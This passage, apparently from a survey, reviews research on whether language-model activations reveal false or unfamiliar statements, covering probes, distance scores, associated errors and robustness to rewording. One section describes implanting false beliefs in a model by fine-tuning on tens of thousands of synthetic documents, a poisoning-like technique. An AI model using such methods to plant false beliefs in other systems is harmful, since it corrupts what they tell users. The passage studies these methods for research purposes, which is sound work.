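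### The same answers with and without labels

To separate the value of distance from the value of labels, researchers can apply both kinds of score to the same activations. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, did this with TruthfulQA. They gave each model a question followed by either a correct or an incorrect answer and kept the activation at the last token. These are some of their AUROCs for three of the models:

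| Score | Uses labels | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | No | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Distance to the nearest cluster centre | No | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Length of the activation | No | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Distance to the two class means | Yes | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| The same, in eight dimensions | Yes | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The local outlier factor compares how densely activations are packed around a given activation with how densely they are packed around its neighbours. The cluster centres come from an algorithm that groups activations without using correctness labels. The labelled scores compare an activation's distance from the mean of the correct answers with its distance from the mean of the incorrect ones. For the last row, the researchers also used the labels to find the eight dimensions most closely related to correctness.

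Most of the improvement came from using the labels to compute two means, and choosing the dimensions added less. The distance formula hardly mattered, since the AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in any of nine models when Cho and colleagues replaced ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance in the eight-dimensional space. Mahalanobis distances to labelled groups can therefore give an AUROC near 0.9, even though distances from unlabelled data gave little more than 0.5 on the same questions.

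Distance can predict correctness with few labels. On Qwen2-7B, distance to the class means reached an AUROC of 0.64 with 10 labelled examples, 0.78 with 25 and 0.91 with 400.

TruthfulQA is a hard test for unlabelled scores because every question appears with both a correct and an incorrect answer. As with Wu and Wei's minimal pairs, detecting how difficult or obscure a question is doesn't help distinguish the correct answer from the incorrect one, so these results are closer to a matched comparison than the others. However, the researchers supplied the answers, and a model may represent its own mistakes differently.

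Training on labels also makes the score depend on the dataset. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other question sets, the average AUROC for each model was between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets at once raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models they tested, but hardly helped the smallest GPT-2 model. The distance-based regression of Vazhentsev and colleagues had also performed worse on new datasets, even though they trained it on several datasets.

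### Local dimension

Cho and colleagues also tested local intrinsic dimension, a different kind of unlabelled score. Across nine models, its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.51 to 0.58, compared with 0.78 to 0.94 for distance to the class means in eight dimensions.

Local dimension estimates how many directions the activations around a point spread out in. If they lie along a line, doubling the radius around the point doubles the number of neighbours. If they fill a plane, it quadruples the number. For a point with T neighbours at distances Q₁ up to Q_T, from nearest to farthest, the standard estimate is

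m = (T − 1) / (log(Q_T/Q₁) + log(Q_T/Q₂) + … + log(Q_T/Q_(T−1)))

This estimate depends only on the ratios between an activation's distances to its neighbours, so it does not measure distance itself. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of about 0.96, and so do neighbours at 10, 20 and 40. The estimate can still rise when an activation is isolated. If the first three neighbours were each 100 units farther away, at 101, 102 and 104, the ratios would all be close to 1 and the estimate would rise to about 41.

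In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) proposed this score as a sign of error. They reasoned that a truthful answer resembles human text, which has a simple structure, while a made-up answer mixes the human writing of the prompt with the model's own patterns and so needs more dimensions. They tested this on four sets of questions, using 2,000 answers per model for each set. A refined version of the estimate averaged an AUROC of 0.746 for Llama 2 7B and 0.764 for Llama 2 13B.

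The best alternative tested was semantic entropy, which generates several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings vary. Its average AUROCs were 0.694 and 0.736. Local dimension worked almost as well when the neighbours came from a different dataset, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.77. Local dimension used no correctness labels, so these results are much more favourable to geometric measures that don't need such labels than Agnimo and colleagues' results are.

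The later test by Cho and colleagues does not refute the earlier result from Yin and colleagues, because it used 20 neighbours and supplied answers, while the earlier study used 500 neighbours and the models' own answers. In the earlier study, accuracy rose with the number of neighbours, so 20 was probably too few. But Yin and colleagues did not compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so their score may have been detecting difficult questions, or the kinds of answers that models give to them, rather than incorrect answers. A test with 500 neighbours on paired answers would help to settle whether distance predicts correctness.

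### Making errors unusual

A density model can also be trained to score errors as anomalies. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) describes one called PCNET, which learns from pairs of factual and hallucinated activations. PCNET maps each activation to a shorter list of numbers and then computes how probable that list is. A low probability is supposed to signal a hallucination, and the score can be tracked token by token as the language model writes.

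PCNET is trained to assign high probability to factual activations and to push hallucinated ones into regions of low probability, at least a set margin away. A successfully trained PCNET would therefore assign hallucinations low probability even if they were not unusual to begin with. Good detection on new data would show that the difference between the two labelled groups generalises, as it would for a truth probe, but not that errors naturally lie far from ordinary activations.

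### Order within a question

A signal may separate true from false answers within every question but still fail when one threshold is used for all questions. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*. Each layer of the model includes a multi-layer perceptron, which holds thousands of fixed vectors called value vectors. For each token, the perceptron multiplies every value vector by a number that depends on the input and adds up the results. The researchers examined that number at the last token of each possible answer to a multiple-choice question.

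Most value vectors had no useful relation to correctness, but for a small share, the number was more often highest, or more often lowest, for the correct answer. PIQA is a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, each with two possible answers. For the best vector on PIQA, the truthful answer's number was consistently further in the expected direction than that of the untruthful answer to the same question. Across questions, however, the numbers for truthful and untruthful answers overlapped heavily, because each question shifted the numbers for both of its answers up or down.

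Pooling the questions therefore hides much of the signal, as it did in the earlier example with scores from 1 to 4. The pooled AUROC approaches 0.5 as the shifts between questions grow relative to the gap within each question.

The same could happen to a distance score, since an activation's distance from a fixed centre depends on the question as well as the answer. However, Cho and colleagues got good results across questions by comparing whole activations with labelled means, which can cancel some of the shifts that affect a single number. Without labels, distance could instead be used to compare several answers to the same question. But that only ranks the answers, and all of them may be wrong if the model has never learned the fact.

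## Why do familiar falsehoods escape detection?

If a model has read almost nothing about a person, it can only guess where that person was born. It can also get a famous person's birthplace wrong, but for a different reason. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" occur together in many texts, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" as fluently as it would state a fact. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use this example to argue that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is drawing on associations with the subject. In their view, the activations look much the same whether the association leads to a true answer or a false one. (Their example of a true completion is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there but took his degrees in New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the association can evidently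 mislead people too.)

### Errors with and without an association

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and kept four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is", and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete it. They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the subject's name:

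1. Record the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens.
2. Run the prompt again while blocking attention to the subject's name. Attention is the mechanism by which a token draws information from earlier tokens, so the rest of the prompt can no longer use the name.
3. Measure how much the probabilities changed.
4. Compare the change with the average change for correct answers. If it is larger, the error is "associated". Otherwise it is "unassociated".

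The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are a token's probabilities before and after blocking, and m is the average of the two,

JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

where the sums run over all tokens. With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of predictions have no token in common. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the model starts by giving one of them a probability of 0.9. If blocking the name lowers that to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.15. If it lowers it to 0.1, the divergence is about 0.53.

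Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so about one error in six was associated. That share was much higher for the best-known people, with popularity estimated by Cheang and colleagues from monthly views of each person's Wikipedia page. In the least popular of three groups, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors, so about 1% of all errors were associated. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so about 29% of errors were associated.

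These are the AUROCs for distinguishing each type of error from correct answers in Llama-3-8B:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
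| Probe on the last token's activation | 0.93 | 0.69 |

A subject's popularity, measured by page views, contains no information about the answer or the model, but it detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. The last-token probe's AUROC of 0.93 on these errors is therefore poor evidence that it detects falsehood, since most of that score could come from recognising obscure subjects. Associated errors mostly concern well-known people, and on these popularity is useless and the probe is much less accurate. With its threshold at 0.5, the probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32%.

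A fine-tuning experiment gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to others. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, close to the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. When trained to decline questions that had led to associated errors, it declined only 33% even of new questions that had led to the same type of error.

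### Recognisable without being far away

Cheang and colleagues found that activations for unassociated errors cluster together rather than appearing as outliers. They measured the cosine similarity between last-token activations within each category. In early layers it was about 0.9 for all three. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. They suggest that information about a well-known subject moves each activation in a different direction, and that when the model has little information about the subject, the activation mostly reflects the template, which many prompts share.

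The activations for the subjects' names were also shorter in unassociated errors, at about 95% of the length for correct answers in the middle layers. This fits the shrinkage that Kang and colleagues observed for novel inputs.

The similarities allow a rough estimate of distance. If every activation is rescaled to length 1, the average squared distance from a group's own mean is 1 minus the average similarity within the group. That gives 0.5 for unassociated errors and 0.8 for correct answers, so on average the errors lie closer to their group's mean than the correct answers do.

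Unassociated errors could even lie closer than correct answers to the centre of the correct answers. This would happen if the two group means pointed in the same direction, which is conceivable because the prompts share templates. The average similarity between an unassociated error and a correct answer would then be √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.32. The error's average squared distance from the mean of correct answers would be 1 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.32, or about 0.57, compared with 0.8 for the correct answers themselves. A detector that treats distance as a sign of error would therefore tend to rate the correct answers as more likely to be wrong than the errors.

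The real means may point in different directions, which would increase the distance, and Cheang and colleagues did not test a distance score. But such a reversal would resemble the one Agnimo and colleagues found for Mahalanobis distance. A probe avoids the problem because it uses labels to locate the errors, wherever they cluster.

### How much of the result comes from the labels?

Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that depend strongly on the subject. As they acknowledge, this makes it unsurprising that information flows from the subject in these errors much as it does in correct answers. As a further check, they disrupted the activations of the subject's name and of the last token, and found that both mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers. This check is only partly independent of the labels, because the last token receives information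 about the subject through the same attention they had blocked to assign them.

The detection results are less circular. The procedure sorts answers only by how much they depend on the subject, so it would not have removed a strong internal signal that "Chicago" was false. If the model had such a signal, a probe trained on associated errors and correct answers could have found it. The best probe reached 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, so it detected some signal.

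However, part of that 0.69 could come from the labels. Every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, and many correct answers fall below that average. If half of the correct answers fell below it and the other half depended on the subject about as much as the associated errors, a score that measured only this dependence would rank every associated error above the first half and order the errors randomly relative to the second. Its AUROC would be 0.75 without any information about truth. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the probe on attention to the subject, which should measure this dependence most directly, reached only 0.58.

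The figure could also understate what activations contain. Llama-3-8B is a small model, the probes trained on only 2,000 examples, and the last-token probe used the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its answer. Wu and Wei's probes, which processed complete statements, became much more accurate in larger models.

Even if the AUROC of 0.69 is accurate, it has two possible explanations. Every associated error might carry a weak signal, or the probe might detect 38% of them perfectly and perform at chance on the rest, since 0.38 + 0.62/2 = 0.69. The second pattern could arise if the model had learned the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in the others. If a model has learned that Obama was born in Chicago, a probe for what the model represents as true should classify that statement as true, which is the right result for a lie detector but the wrong one for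 a fact-checker.

### Falsehoods a model has learned

Researchers usually don't know which falsehoods a model has learned, but they can teach it some. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they had another language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They call the method synthetic document finetuning.

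They grouped the claims by how strongly the model's existing knowledge opposed them:

| Class | Example of a false claim | Conflict with what the model has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None in the training text |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of that event |
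| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge of the world |

Slocum and colleagues picked surprising events from after the model's cutoff, and in the false versions those events did not happen. Even before fine-tuning, the model often favoured the false version. A model trained before November 2026 is in the same situation with the Riemann hypothesis.

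To test the model's internal representations, they trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to pairs of true and false statements about each implanted claim. They counted a pair only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false, which random labelling would do a quarter of the time. After fine-tuning, the probe did this for most pairs in every class except the egregious one, a higher rate than uncertainty alone would produce.

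A model does not necessarily believe a claim that a probe classifies as true. Slocum and colleagues also tried to convince the model of each claim with a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The ordinary probe again classified most of the false claims as true, except for egregious ones. But the prompted model often gave up the claims when challenged or told to reason from first principles. After document finetuning, the model usually kept them, even when a second model argued against them for four turns. Egregious claims were again the exception. For example, the model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

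Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder by looking for any linear direction that could distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. They used synthetic documents to teach 20 false and 20 true facts to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not taught it this way. They trained probes on statements about 59 of the 60 facts and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. Including true facts among those taught made it harder for a probe to succeed simply by recognising that a claim came from the synthetic documents.

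This adversarial probe identified most of the false facts, including egregious ones that the ordinary probe had missed. It failed on every false claim about an event after the training cutoff and on three of the five about events before the cutoff. Those claims were linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. The other false claims still differed from genuine knowledge in the activations, even where the model behaved as though it believed them.

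That difference might reflect the style of the training documents rather than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues broke the adversarial probe's direction into simpler features and found that some responded to "normalness", meaning that a text was statistically typical or culturally conventional. Their synthetic training documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and they suspect that the probe relied on this. If so, the documents' style produced something close to a novelty signal, which helped to detect the falsehoods. Documents written in a plainer style might not produce that signal. The probe also used features associated with hypothetical scenarios, which are more suggestive of disbelief.

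Models do not seem to need credible sources to learn a falsehood. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even though the model easily recognised it when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Plausibility mattered far more than the notice. On most of their measures, the probability the model assigned to a false answer before fine-tuning explained about 60% of the variation in how strongly it came to believe the claim.

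### False facts supplied in the prompt

Training normally makes a claim both familiar and believed. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) separated the two by fine-tuning a model to treat whatever appeared in a special tag as something it knew. Each training document came after a tag containing the true or false fact it assumed. At test time, they put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model questions that depended on it.

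An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as the source, in either its answer or its written reasoning. On simple questions about new facts, Qwen3-8B's answers met this test 9% of the time before fine-tuning, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

A model could learn to give such answers while still representing the fact as false. Sutradhar and Roger therefore checked the activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in a middle layer will affect the output and expresses that effect as words. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared as the model processed each answer. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the fine-tuned model, they appeared about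 as weakly for false facts as for true ones.

The original model's own answers usually did not treat the false facts as true, so for this comparison Sutradhar and Roger gave it answers that the fine-tuned model had written. Both models therefore processed text that treated the false fact as true, but because of the fine-tuning, only the original showed a strong signal of falsehood.

The new facts did not appear in the training data, so the fine-tuned model had not become familiar with them individually. A false statement can evidently lose its internal marks of falsehood without becoming common in the training text, if the model has learned to treat its source as reliable. The belief was shallower than one produced by training on documents about a single fact, since the model backed down more often when a user objected. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, but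 belief also rose with the number of training facts on two public datasets, though it was lower there.

The lens covers only a fixed list of words, so it could miss doubt that a model represents in some other way. It might also be less accurate after fine-tuning, because Sutradhar and Roger fitted it to the original model.

### Claims that people used to believe

Some falsehoods are familiar because people once believed them. For example, many physicists in Charles Darwin's lifetime accepted the claim "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a language model represents such claims as true. For each of 15 historical figures or types, including Darwin, Thucydides and a Victorian spiritualist, they collected 120 false claims the person would probably have believed. They matched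 these by topic with 120 false claims the person would have rejected. Because all the claims are false, the comparison isolates the effect of past belief.

On Llama 3.3 70B, a truth probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements gave these average scores, with higher scores meaning "true":

| Claims | Average probe score |
|---|---|
| True, and accepted in the person's era | +0.41 |
| False, but believed in the person's era | −1.10 |
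| False, and rejected in the person's era | −0.97 |

Although many people had once believed these claims, the probe classified them as false and scored them slightly lower than claims that were false by the standards of their own time.

The activations did contain information about past belief. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to distinguish once-believed falsehoods from other falsehoods, and it was right 95.2% of the time. The second probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. Two random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.023, positive or negative.

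Ying and colleagues showed that angles between probes can mislead, so the average scores are stronger evidence. On the truth probe, the two groups of false claims differ by 0.13, while the once-believed claims score 1.51 below the true ones. So the model distinguishes whether people of that era would have agreed with a claim from whether it is true, and the truth probe responds almost entirely to whether it is true.

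The truth probe detects falsehoods about the aether, but Cheang and colleagues' probes had difficulty detecting associated errors. The studies used different models and kinds of statement, so the difference could have several causes. One may be that modern texts about the aether usually explain that it does not exist, so the training data include the correction along with the claim. By contrast, a model may have read thousands of pages connecting Obama with Chicago without learning equally well where he was born. A falsehood about a familiar topic can therefore still be easy to detect, as long as the model has also learned that it is false.

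Superseded science is a favourable case for this reason, and the result may not extend to misconceptions that many people still repeat as fact. Another language model wrote the statements, so their wording may also be less common in the training data than the beliefs they express. The models being tested also did not give these claims as their own answers. When a model asserts them while playing a historical character, what it says can differ from what it represents as true, which is closer to the problem of deception.

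### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A model can also give a false answer without being instructed to, even when it is able to give the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They obtained six answers to each question and counted the fact as known if all six matched the reference answer. All six matched for about 66% of the questions in TriviaQA and 31% to 35% of those in Natural Questions.

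They then asked the same models the known questions with different opening instructions. Some instructions asked for accuracy, some resembled ordinary requests for help, and others contained spelling mistakes or described a weak student. The models now got 3% to 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times wrong, depending on the model, dataset and instruction. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

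The new prompts also contained one worked example, compared with three in the knowledge test, so the wording of the instructions may not explain every change. But Simhi and colleagues found further evidence that these errors differ from those caused by ignorance. They calculated the difference between average activations for correct and wrong answers and added it to the model's activations. This corrected between 13% and 21% of errors on known TriviaQA questions, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. This adjustment adds no information about Greenland, so when it produces the right answer, the model must already have been able to supply it.

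Some errors on known questions were also confident. Simhi and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and how much several answers to the same question varied in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions still fell on the confident side. Under realistic prompts, Mistral gave wrong answers to about 9% of the known questions in Natural Questions. About 40% of those errors were confident by the first measure, which amounts to a little under 4% of the known questions.

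On Natural Questions, these confident errors were much more likely to recur under another prompt than randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, so they were not just random fluctuations in confidence. For Llama, the overlap was about 26% by the first measure, compared with 5% for the random sets. A model that repeatedly makes the same confident mistake may have a strong association that overrides what it can otherwise recall.

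Methods that rely on low confidence detected most errors well but did badly on confident ones. Much of that gap exists because Simhi and colleagues selected these errors for high confidence. Linear probes on activations, by contrast, were only slightly less accurate on confident errors than on errors in general, and training them with extra examples of confident errors improved them slightly. In Cheang and colleagues' results, the last-token probe also outperformed output probability on associated errors, scoring 0.69 against 0.49. Activations may therefore be most useful when a model is confidently wrong about something it knows, although these studies did not separate associated errors by whether the model knew the right answer.

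Simhi and colleagues adopt an earlier definition of dishonesty that covers any answer that conflicts with what a model knows. This is broader than lying, because Llama may not have represented "Arctic fox" as false when it gave that answer, even though it could answer correctly under another prompt.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested whether the right answer could be found in a model's activations when the model made an error. They gave factual questions to eight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. When a model failed to choose the first token of the correct answer, they applied the model's output layer to activations from its middle layers, a technique called the logit lens. They then checked whether the correct token scored higher than up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

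In the middle layers, the correct token beat all eight alternatives in 23% to 42% of failures. Chance would give about 11%, and a control probe trained on random labels picked the correct token in 10% to 15%. In a substantial minority of failures, then, the middle layers contained evidence for the right answer that did not determine the final output. The estimate depends on the method. Ruscio and Thompson also used two trained readers, and all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. They caution against treating a decodable answer as a belief, since later layers may change or suppress it.

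In the same study, a model's final activations, averaged over all questions, favoured the chosen wrong token over the correct one in 67% to 82% of failures. This built-in preference correlated with how often a token occurs in ordinary text, so a familiar wrong answer tends to start with an advantage. Yet removing the direction associated with word frequency recovered the correct token in only 2% to 5% of failures, while raising support for the correct answer to the level typical of successes recovered 83% to 92%. Correcting most of these errors therefore seems to require stronger support for the right answer, rather than just a weaker preference for common words.

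## What happens to true statements that are unfamiliar?

An unfamiliar truth is a correct statement that had little or no support in the model's training text. It is the reverse of a repeated falsehood, which a model may represent as true because the training text repeated it. An unfamiliar truth may be a well-known fact in strange wording, such as "In France, Paris is", or an obscure fact in ordinary wording, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France", one of the true statements that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad collected. Strange wording is easier to study because researchers can reword statements that a model handles well. To study obscure facts, they have to find out what the model has not learned.

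### Known facts in strange wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested ten models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters on four datasets. The simplest, True-False, consists of short statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The other three, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, pair a question with a right or wrong answer. The researchers altered the text in five ways:

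- They added between one and five typos.
- They inserted stray punctuation marks, from one every 25 characters to one every 5.
- They rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- They negated statements, which also swapped the labels "true" and "false".
- They translated statements into French and Spanish by machine.

The measure of novelty was the average perplexity of each altered dataset. For the OLMo models, this measure could be checked against the pretraining text, which is public. Across 12 versions of True-False, perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often the statements' six-token sequences appeared in that text, so versions with higher perplexity tended to contain rarer sequences.

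Haller and colleagues then trained a new probe on some of the statements in each altered version and tested it on the rest. A probe trained only on clean text could fail on altered text because the truth direction had moved, even if true and false statements were still far apart. A retrained probe can find the new direction. If it also does worse, the activations of true and false statements have become harder to separate.

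In most cases, AUROC fell as perplexity rose. On the original True-False statements, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96, and so did a small neural network trained on the same activations. As perplexity rose, AUROC fell with a slope of −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the neural network, although the study's appendix swaps these two figures. A third method is to ask the model whether a statement is correct and measure the probability of each answer. Its AUROC fell faster, with a slope of −0.64.

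Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but some are far below −1, which is impossible if both variables are measured in their own standard deviations. The slopes are therefore useful for rough comparisons between models and datasets, but not for calculating how many points AUROC falls for a given rise in perplexity.

### Errors in both directions

The falling AUROC means that strangely worded truths and falsehoods become harder to tell apart, not that truths as a group start to look false. In the toy model, the means of true and false statements were 3 apart, and a threshold halfway between them misclassified about 7% of each group. If strange wording pulled the means together until they were 1 apart, the AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.76, and the same threshold would misclassify 31% of each group.

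A probe that hasn't been retrained will reject many true statements and accept fewer false ones if the wording shifts the activations for both toward the false end of its axis. Haller and colleagues' design deliberately excludes this problem, so their results show how much of the distinction between true and false a retrained probe could recover, not how an existing probe would fail.

Ignorance of the facts does not explain the decline either. When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original form, the AUROC was higher than on the full set, but it fell at least as steeply with increasing perplexity. The slope for the neural network was −0.67 on these questions and −0.53 on the full set.

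Some of the decline may occur simply because a typo in a name can remove the information needed to judge the statement. The researchers also chose the best layer using the original text and kept that layer for the altered versions. If a model needs more layers to interpret a garbled or translated sentence, the signal might appear in a later layer.

The choice of layers could also matter for the comparison between models. These are the appendix's slopes on True-False, for five of the ten:

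| Model | Linear probe | Neural network | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |

The largest model, Llama 70B, was the least robust when measured by probes, but its answers were more robust than those of the two smaller Llamas. It evidently still distinguished many altered truths from falsehoods in ways that the probes missed. Haller and colleagues probed layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. In an 80-layer model, none of these falls between 64 and 80% of the depth, where Wu and Wei's probes worked best and improved with model size. The steep slope for Llama 70B is therefore weak evidence that larger models have more fragile knowledge.

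Gemma's flat slopes are also ambiguous. Strange wording may not affect its representation of truth, but a probe that performed at chance on every version would also have a flat slope. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason. Its AUROC was only 0.59 before they altered anything.

### When perplexity is a poor guide

Translation lowered the AUROC more than most other changes but did not measurably raise perplexity, so a monitor based on perplexity would not detect this drop. French and Spanish are common in web text, so a translated sentence can be quite predictable even though the model separates true from false less well in that language.

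Negation had little effect on perplexity or on the retrained probes, which helps to explain the earlier failures on sentences containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann had trained their probes on affirmative statements, but a probe trained on negated statements could still classify them as true or false. The model's own answers, when it was asked directly, became less accurate after negation.

AUROC fell less steeply for some MMLU subjects with high perplexity than for others with low perplexity. Computer security had an average perplexity of 20, an initial AUROC of 0.78 and a slope of −0.41. For high school US history, the figures were 6.3, 0.81 and −1.80. Haller and colleagues conclude that better coverage in the pretraining data does not by itself make knowledge more robust. But the history questions were nearly eight times as long as the computer security questions. Long passages are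 easier to predict because each token has more context, and a few typos change their average perplexity very little. Length could therefore explain both the low perplexity and the steep slope.

A shallow slope can also reflect a low starting AUROC rather than robustness. Electrical engineering had high perplexity and a slope of only −0.20, but its AUROC began at 0.64 and had little room to fall.

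Probes were less accurate on the more plausible true and false statements in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* than on the statements in the original True-False dataset, even though the more plausible statements had much lower perplexity. Perplexity is a better guide to how much garbling a given set of statements hurts probe accuracy than to which set is harder for probes.

### Names that mean nothing to the model

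The correct output for an unfamiliar fact depends on what the probe is meant to detect. A probe used for fact-checking should classify "The city of Mâcon is located in France" as true. A probe for what the model represents as true should do so only if the model has learned something about Mâcon. Otherwise, it should indicate that the model represents the statement as neither true nor false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built probes with this third option. Since they could not know which real facts a model had missed, they used statements about invented things, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." They compared several kinds of probe on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

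Some of the probes had only the labels "true" and "false", but could abstain through a method called conformal prediction. This method uses the scores of labelled statements to determine which labels are compatible with a new statement's score. If exactly one label is compatible, the probe reports it. If both or neither are compatible, the probe abstains.

The toy model shows how such a probe can still classify nonsense with high confidence. About 90% of true statements score between −0.14 and 3.14, and about 90% of false ones between −3.14 and 0.14. A simple version of the method would abstain if a new score fell between −0.14 and 0.14, or beyond 3.14 in either direction. It would classify an invented statement that scored 2 as true, however far the statement's activation was from the training data along every other axis.

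The two-way probes often made the mistake of confidently classifying statements about invented things as true or false, even when they could abstain. Asking the models directly did not solve the problem, because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

Probes trained on all three labels did substantially better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method trains separate probes to recognise true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, then converts the three scores into probabilities. Each probe learns which tokens carry the signal instead of always using the last one. An ordinary three-way classifier that used only the last token did about as well, so much of the gain came from the third label. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method transferred better to other subjects and handled whole sentences better.

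They also compared the direction that identified truths with the direction that identified falsehoods. If the two were exact opposites, both would lie on a single line, with an effective rank of 1. The effective rank for their method was 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. A statement can therefore score low on both directions and fall into the third class.

However, the third class may be narrower than "unknown to the model". An invented name can be oddly spelled as well as meaningless, and a probe could learn to detect the spelling. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared real but obscure athletes with invented ones in four Polish language models. If the models had no information about either group, only some property of the names could separate them. A measure of how activity was spread across neurons separated the groups with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, and a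 linear probe reached 0.82 to 0.91. Brzezinka notes that some familiarity with the real names may have contributed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing their probes on facts from after a model's training cutoff, where the names could be familiar and only the fact would be new.

### Unfamiliar statements as context

Unfamiliar material can also disturb a model's judgement of ordinary truths. Dies, Maynard and colleagues tested this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, using 21 models and the same three subjects. They used two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. Fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", come from stories that probably appear in the training text. Synthetic statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", contain invented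 names.

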